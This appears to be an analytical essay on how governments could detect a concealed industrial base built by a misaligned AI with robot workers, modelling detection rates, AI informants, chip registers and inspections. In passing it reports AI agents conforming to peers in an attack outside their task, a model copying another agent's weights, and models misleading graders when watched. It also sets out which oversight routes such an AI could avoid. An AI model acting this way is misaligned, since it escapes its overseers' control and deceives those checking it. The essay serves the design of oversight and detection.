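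Experiments support the idea that copies of a model can behave differently. At one stage of its training, OLMo-3-7B copied another agent's weights in about 9 per cent of runs. But copies can also influence one another. One of the July agents acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "peers doing it. We should continue." Human workers also conform, but they do not all start with the same character.

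This makes the absence of informants in July hard to interpret. If 1,200 agents had decided independently and none had informed, the chance of any one agent informing would probably be below a quarter of 1 per cent. But about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Even at a quarter of 1 per cent, a base with 1,000 workers who decided independently would have about a 92 per cent chance of being exposed by at least one informant.

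Similarity among the machines would help investigators if they obtained a copy of the model. They could try thousands of arguments and offers on it, and an approach that persuaded the copy might persuade many of the workers. Success with one human technician is much weaker evidence that the same approach would work on another. However, the copy might recognise the test and give misleading answers, as some models did when they thought people were watching their grading.

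### Workforces with several models

A base would probably run on more than one model. It might use a large model for planning, smaller ones to control robots, and perhaps others that the misaligned AI had taken from different companies. A small program that only controls a gripper adds no chance of exposure. But the table suggests that adding a new model that understands what is happening and can tell somebody raises the chance of exposure more than adding copies of an old one.

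One model that is unusually likely to inform could add more risk of exposure than a dozen that are unlikely to. If copies of the main model had a 1 per cent chance of informing and a second model had a 50 per cent chance, the base would have about a 50 per cent chance of exposure. The misaligned AI would have reason to avoid the second model, but might not know which model that was. The replication's inconsistent results suggest that even developers would struggle to predict which models would inform.

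Models from different companies may also be less independent than assumed in the table, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. In July, almost all the agents came from two OpenAI models, and neither model produced an informant.

Renting AI workers from a commercial provider would bring back human witnesses. The provider would have records of the account and perhaps of the work, and its staff could read them if they became suspicious. They might notice a customer whose agents ran a large factory and never dealt with a person.

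### Paying an AI to inform

Governments pay human whistleblowers, and they could try to reward AI systems that disclose misconduct. An AI has no family to bring to safety and no obvious use for a salary, but it might value a promise to preserve its weights, keep it running, or spend money on a cause it cares about.

An offer from investigators could matter a great deal if the workers are copies of one model. Suppose it raises each worker's chance of informing from 1 to 20 per cent. Among 1,000 people deciding independently, at least one was already almost certain to inform, so the offer adds almost nothing. If identical copies all make the same choice, the offer raises the chance of exposure from 1 to 20 per cent. But if the offer gave the model no reason to inform, it would fail with every copy.

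The AI would also need to believe the government's promise. It cannot normally own property or sue a government that breaks its word, and it might suspect that the offer was only a test. A government could build some trust by publicly keeping small promises to AI systems. That would still not persuade an AI that expected to gain far more from the base's success, and some AIs might want things that no government should grant.

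Rewards would also encourage false reports, since an AI can produce convincing documents with almost no effort. Investigators could reduce this risk by giving rewards only after they had confirmed a report physically, for example by finding the plant where the informant said it was. An AI could also help start a scheme in order to report it later for the reward. Smaller rewards for informants who had organised the scheme would discourage this, but would also discourage the systems that knew most about its purpose from reporting it.

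An offer can work only if the AI has heard of it and can respond. The few July agents that thought about reporting did not look for a way to do it. Governments could publish an address where any AI agent could send evidence. Setting it up would cost little, and most of the cost would come from checking the reports.

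## How much longer could a base without people stay hidden?

How much longer a base without workers could stay hidden depends on how much of the risk of discovery would have come from workers. A simple model gives the exact relationship, but nobody has good figures to put into it.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose that each route has the same chance of exposing the base every year, and that the routes work independently. Their yearly rates then add up, and the average time to discovery is one divided by the total:

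T = 1 / (h + b + p + d)

Here h is the rate for human sources, b for purchases, p for physical traces and d for stolen data. In an invented example, h and b are each 0.10 per year, and p and d are each 0.05. The total is 0.30, so investigators find the base after 3.3 years on average. Without workers, h falls to zero and the total falls to 0.20, which raises the average time to five years and gives the owner 20 more months.

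The result depends on the share of the total that human sources supply. If it is a third, as here, removing them increases the average time the base stays hidden by 50 per cent. If it is a tenth, the time increases by only 11 per cent, and if it is nine tenths, the time becomes ten times as long.

Grimes's leak rates show how uncertain that share is. For 1,000 workers, his lowest rate makes h about 0.004, and replacing them all with robots would keep the base hidden five weeks longer. A rate a hundred times higher is quite possible, and would make h about 0.4 and the gain more than three years.

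### Growth in the extra time

A delay of 20 months matters much more if the base is growing fast. A base that doubled every year would be ten times its original size after 3.3 years and 32 times after five, so the delay would make it about three times as large when investigators found it. At 3 per cent a year, a normal growth rate for a national economy, the same delay would make it only 5 per cent larger.

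The nearest published figures for an automated economy come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even with the slowdown, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, doubling every 13 or 14 months, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year, while the number of AI workers doubles once or twice a year.

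Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) considers a case in which America's economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. America's economy would double in nine months and, if the two started level, would be nine times the size of China's after a decade. The blog's author contributed some of the writing to *Plan A*, so this is not an independent estimate. Many economists expect growth to stay near its present rate.

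A hidden base would probably grow more slowly than an open economy with the same technology, because it could not buy from every supplier or build wherever the ore was best. But it could put nearly all its output into expansion, whereas an open economy also has to feed and house people. Doubling every year is therefore a reasonable guess for the worst case, but a poor one for a base with the robots of 2026.

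Investigators should worry most about a base that stays hidden for a decade, because if it doubled in size every year, it would grow a thousandfold in that time. At the invented rates, the chance of this is 5 per cent with workers and 14 per cent without. Removing the workers lengthens the average delay before discovery by only half, but it makes a decade of concealment almost three times as likely.

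### A larger base is easier to find

The rates would be unlikely to stay constant while the base grew a thousandfold, because a larger base buys more, gives off more heat and, if it employs people, employs more of them. In the table, the base starts with the same invented rates and doubles in size every year. The table shows how this growth affects the median time to discovery, by which investigators would have found half of all such bases.

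| How the rates change | Median time with workers | Median time without workers | Growth by then, with and without workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay constant | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 5 times; 11 times |
| They rise with the square root of the base's size | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 times; 4.9 times |
| They rise in proportion to its size | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 times; 3.4 times |

The extra time the owner gains by having no workers shrinks from 14 months to seven and then to five. Starting with a smaller and less conspicuous base would delay discovery with or without workers, but it would barely increase that gain. If the chance of detection rises in proportion to size, a base without workers is as easy to find as one with workers once it is 50% larger. A base that doubles in size every year grows that much in seven months, so the median gain cannot exceed seven months.

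How much size matters depends on what everyone else is building. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a secret AI that used its robots to build better robots, computers and drones would very probably be noticed in a world that had given up advanced chips. In *Plan A*'s world, which has a huge robot economy, the reader thinks a hidden AI could instead try to take over some of the existing computers and robots. A growing plant would also stand out much less there. The bottom row of the table therefore suits a concealed site in a world with few robots, and the top row suits a registered company growing at the same pace as its competitors.

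### When the routes depend on one another

Losing human sources can also weaken the other routes to discovery. Foreign labourers at Peenemünde helped British analysts interpret their aerial photographs, and an Iraqi engineer seems to have told inspectors where to look for the calutrons. Suppose each of the other routes becomes 40 per cent less effective without such tips. Their combined rate falls from 0.20 to 0.12, and the average time to discovery rises to 8.3 years. The owner then gains five years instead of 20 months, and a base that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years.

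The simple model also assumes that the chance of discovery each year doesn't depend on earlier failures. In practice, an analyst who mistakes a plant for an ordinary smelter this year will probably repeat the mistake next year, while a worker may lose patience and talk at any time. Suppose that half of all hidden bases are well disguised, so that purchases, traces and stolen data together expose them at a rate of only 0.04 per year, and that the other half are badly disguised, with a rate of 0.36. The average rate is still 0.20. If human sources add 0.10 to both rates, the average time to discovery is 4.7 years. Without human sources it is almost 14 years, because the well-disguised bases stay hidden for 25 years on average.

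Human workers thus help investigators most at sites that all other detection methods miss. Nobody knows how many bases would be that well disguised, and this uncertainty affects the answer more than the exact value of any single rate.

Replacing workers with robots might raise the rate of discovery through stolen data, because machines keep more complete records than people do. If that rate rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the base without workers would stay hidden for four years on average, only eight months longer than the base with them.

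The workers might also be less useful as sources than workers were in the past. Mulligan points out that crime-prediction software could help a counterintelligence service predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents. An AI that employed some people could use similar software to watch for investigators approaching them. It would then have less reason to replace these workers, because few would get the chance to talk.

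### From finding a site to proving its purpose

All these calculations treat discovery as a single event, but investigators may know about a site for years before they can show what it is for. Suppose they find a base with workers at a rate of 0.25 per year, of which human sources contribute 0.05, and then learn its purpose at a rate of 0.30 per year, of which human sources contribute 0.20. Finding the base takes four years on average and learning its purpose another 3.3, for a total of 7.3 years. Without workers, the two steps take five and ten years, for a total of 15. Most of the owner's extra time, about 6.7 of 7.7 years, comes after investigators have found the site.

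The example assumes that human workers know the base's purpose, or know enough to work it out. If the AI has deceived all of them, human sources reveal much less at this stage, so the owner gains less by removing the workers.

Governments can shorten the wait for proof by inspecting. If inspections added 1.0 a year to the rate at which investigators learn a known site's purpose, the average total time to proof would be 4.8 years with workers and 5.9 without. Doing without workers would then give the owner about one extra year of secrecy instead of nearly eight. A right to enter suspicious sites would therefore remove most of the delay caused by the lack of insiders, provided that inspectors could recognise the purpose once inside.

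Even good evidence might not lead to prompt action. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of *Plan A*, compares detecting dangerous AI with detecting a nuclear attack. Radar can show each side that missiles are in the air, and both sides know this. For AI, the warning may be the opinion of a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. The critique also complains that the scenario gives governments no way to settle disputes except bargaining, threats and destroying each other's computers. If two governments disagreed about an automated plant, the plant might keep growing while they argued.

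*Plan A* offers a partial answer for industry. In its scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten, countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they all monitor closely. A fast-growing robot factory outside a zone would break the rules whatever it made, so a government could close it before investigators proved who controlled it.

### The search for hidden chips in *Plan A*

The AI Futures Project has also made the closest published estimate of how well governments could find a secret AI programme. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect, and each assumes the other will try to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

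Most AI chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and these are hard to hide. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 99 per cent of the chips are in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Neither finding large data centres nor tracing chips through sales records requires an informant inside, so both methods would also work against a data centre run by robots.

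The forecasters are 80 per cent confident that China, with a year to prepare, could secretly keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of about 200 million worldwide. It would need roughly 220 megawatts if it were as efficient as a Google site in Nebraska should be by late 2028. A single data centre that size would be very conspicuous, but the same power could supply more than 20 centres of ten megawatts each, and data centres smaller than that are hard to recognise from above.

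The hidden chips would be dangerous only if they produced a powerful AI before somebody found them. The forecasters calculate that this would take more than a decade, because progress depends heavily on computing power and the covert project has little of it. A misaligned AI that was already very capable would not need to do that research, and might use the same number of chips to run its mines and factories. The estimate of how many chips could escape a search therefore applies to a hidden base much better than the estimate of how long they would be harmless.

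Experience so far with tracking chips is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export rules. The middle estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's total computing power and more than the covert project has in *Plan A*. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the middle estimate.

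But the smugglers were hiding chips only from the United States, and the buyers' government had no reason to help the Americans find them. Under a joint agreement, both governments would be searching. Still, Epoch's estimate shows that very large numbers of chips can go missing from sellers' records after the first sale, so the forecasters' figure depends on resellers' records and cooperative governments. Kokotajlo's group gives something like *Plan A* only a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

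A base would also be hard to run on one hidden stockpile of chips. The reader who commented on the scenario believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a base that stayed hidden for the five years of the simple model would have to replace most of its chips in that time, using either a supplier or its own chip factory.

The same reader thinks it more than 70 per cent likely that espionage would reveal a covert project. If that meant within ten years, the rate of discovery would be about 0.12 a year, close to the invented rate for human sources in the simple model. However, this estimate is one person's guess about a government project, and espionage includes hacking as well as human agents.

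### Lie detectors

By 2040 in the scenario, the forecasters are very confident that no covert project exists. Their confidence comes partly from better lie detectors and partly from ways to monitor AI without exposing private data. They think a project of the size they describe would very probably come to light even without these inventions, but they are less sure of this.

When a reader asked why the scenario neglected technologies other than AI, the AI Futures Project said it had considered lie detectors, robots and military power. The lie detectors seem to be meant for people. A government could use them when asking its rival's ministers and engineers whether they knew of a secret data centre. No government can hide a large project without telling some of its own officials, so reliably testing a few hundred well-chosen people might be enough to reveal it.

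A base without workers has no staff to take a lie detector test, and if a misaligned AI built it, the country's ministers could truthfully deny knowing about it. Investigators could still question the people who signed its leases, approved its permits or repaired its machines. Anyone who had been deceived would pass, because they believe what they are saying, but someone who knowingly helped might fail. A lie detector for AI systems would be a separate invention, and it would probably need access to the model's internal workings, which investigators would not have until they obtained a copy of the model.

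### What other proposals expect from insiders

Proposals for enforcing AI agreements rely on informants to different degrees, depending on what they restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the amount of computing that anyone may use to train an AI. It enforces this limit by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them, which doesn't require informants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to locate chips: inspectors can visit and count them, or the chips can report their own position. Inspections could begin immediately but need access to the building.

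Research is much harder to control through hardware. Scher's paper deals with banned research, so it gives more attention to rewards for whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* falls between these positions. It proposes that inspectors visit data centres and chip factories, and that they interview staff and read documents at AI companies.

Governments could also combine approaches so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. AI chips could have built-in security features, separate devices could monitor them from outside, and whistleblower programmes and interviews could cover what the hardware missed. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this hardware. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken checks that rely on people. If that happened before the hardware was ready, investigators would have few reliable checks left.

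An industrial base is physical, so the detection measures that would still work if it had no staff are mostly the ones that deal with hardware.

| Measure | If the base has no staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Still works | Smuggling, resale, and chips that the base makes itself |
| Chips that report their location | Still works | Robots could tamper with the chips without human witnesses |
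| Inspections | Still work | Inspectors need to know about the site and have the right to enter |
| Energy monitoring | Still works | Many honest users, and power that the base generates itself |
| Rewards for suppliers and contractors | Still work | Most have no idea that they have seen anything unusual |
| Interviews with staff | Only builders and former contractors remain | Their knowledge goes out of date |
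| Rewards and asylum for staff | No people remain to claim them | An AI informant might not want what governments offer |

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip registers with the American rules for addictive medicines. Factories that make these medicines and pharmacies that buy them must register and accept inspections. An inspector can compare a pharmacy's deliveries with its stock and find a shortage even if nobody there reports it.

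The register would become less useful as technology improved. Astral Codex Ten warns that training a dangerous AI may eventually take no more chips than a university department owns, and then anyone could hide them. But a base would still need many chips to run a large number of robots. Governments could also register robots, but this would be a much bigger task because many more companies make robots than make advanced chips. The critique of *Plan A* mentions that the scenario extends its checks to the robot workforce.

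Rewards for suppliers would probably need to be more specific than rewards for whistleblowers, because a supplier sees only an odd order, while a worker usually knows when his employer has told him to lie. Governments could tell the few makers of precision tools and chip-making chemicals which combinations of purchases to look for, and pay for reports that led to an undeclared site.

### Rules written for human cheats

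These schemes mostly assume that the cheater is a government or a company with a lot to lose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* builds on this assumption to argue that verification need not stop every forbidden computation. Members of an agreement want any cheating to stay secret, so they hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by what they would lose, is high enough. A government that would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught should obey the rules once the chance of detection exceeds 10 per cent.

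A misaligned AI may have much less to lose. If it expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down anyway, a high chance of detection may not deter it. Investigators could not then count on the threat of discovery to prevent a base, and would have to find it while it was still small enough to close. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* tries to change the AI's incentives by preparing to trade with an AI that escaped, so that the AI would not have to treat humans entirely as enemies. An AI that could get some of what it wanted by negotiating would have more to lose by building in secret.

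In other respects a misaligned AI would be easier to investigate than a government. A cheating state controls its own police, customs officers and electricity companies, and can turn foreign inspectors away at the border, but an AI without a state behind it has none of these powers. The country where the AI built its base would want to find it, and could search company records and enter buildings without negotiating a treaty. Much of the difficulty that the AI Futures Project allows for in a search for chips comes from the cheating state's resistance, so a search for a rogue AI's chips might do better.

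This advantage would disappear if the AI had powerful human allies or could alter official records. An electricity company's list of large customers is useful only if nobody has hacked the company and removed a name. Investigators could reduce this risk by keeping offline copies of important registers and comparing them with readings from equipment the company does not control.

### Resident inspectors at automated sites

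Governments could replace some of the missing witnesses by requiring human inspectors to live and work at every large automated site. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked large vehicles as they left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

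*Article VII*, the chip-verification clause of a draft treaty, would require the parties to accept continuous checks at declared groups of AI chips. These could include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a declared computation at another facility and compare the results. Factories and mines would need different checks, such as weighing incoming ore and outgoing products.

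A resident inspector would be a better source than most human workers would have been. He would know what to look for, have access to the whole plant and answer to someone other than its owner. An AI could still stage what he saw, as the Soviet staff of Biopreparat did for visitors in 1991, and might threaten or bribe him. Rotating inspectors regularly and giving each a direct line to his own agency would make this harder. The AI would have to deceive each new inspector, and any of them might notice that the plant used twice as much power as its stated product required.

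A rule requiring inspectors at every large automated site would help mainly by making undeclared sites illegal in themselves, since the operators of a hidden base would not ask for an inspector. In the earlier example with separate steps, investigators took five years to find a base without workers and another ten to learn its purpose. Under the rule, the authorities could close such a base, or put people inside it, as soon as they found it, without first spending ten years establishing what it was for.

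A base that operated openly under a false purpose would be harder to detect, because its owner could register it and accept the inspectors, who would then have to recognise the deception themselves. Suppose that instead of living at every site, inspectors visited a randomly chosen fifth of them each year and recognised a false account half the time. They would add about 0.10 a year to the rate of discovery, the same as the human sources in the first example, and the average time to discovery would fall from five years back to 3.3.

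Such a programme could be expensive, since four inspectors at each of 5,000 sites would make a staff of 20,000. Companies would also worry about their trade secrets. Monitoring the computers may be cheaper. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the first equipment under *Plan A* in the single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. But the critique of *Plan A* objects that this monitoring would let governments read almost everything people and businesses did with AI. Inspectors who counted robots and weighed ore would learn far less about anyone's private life.
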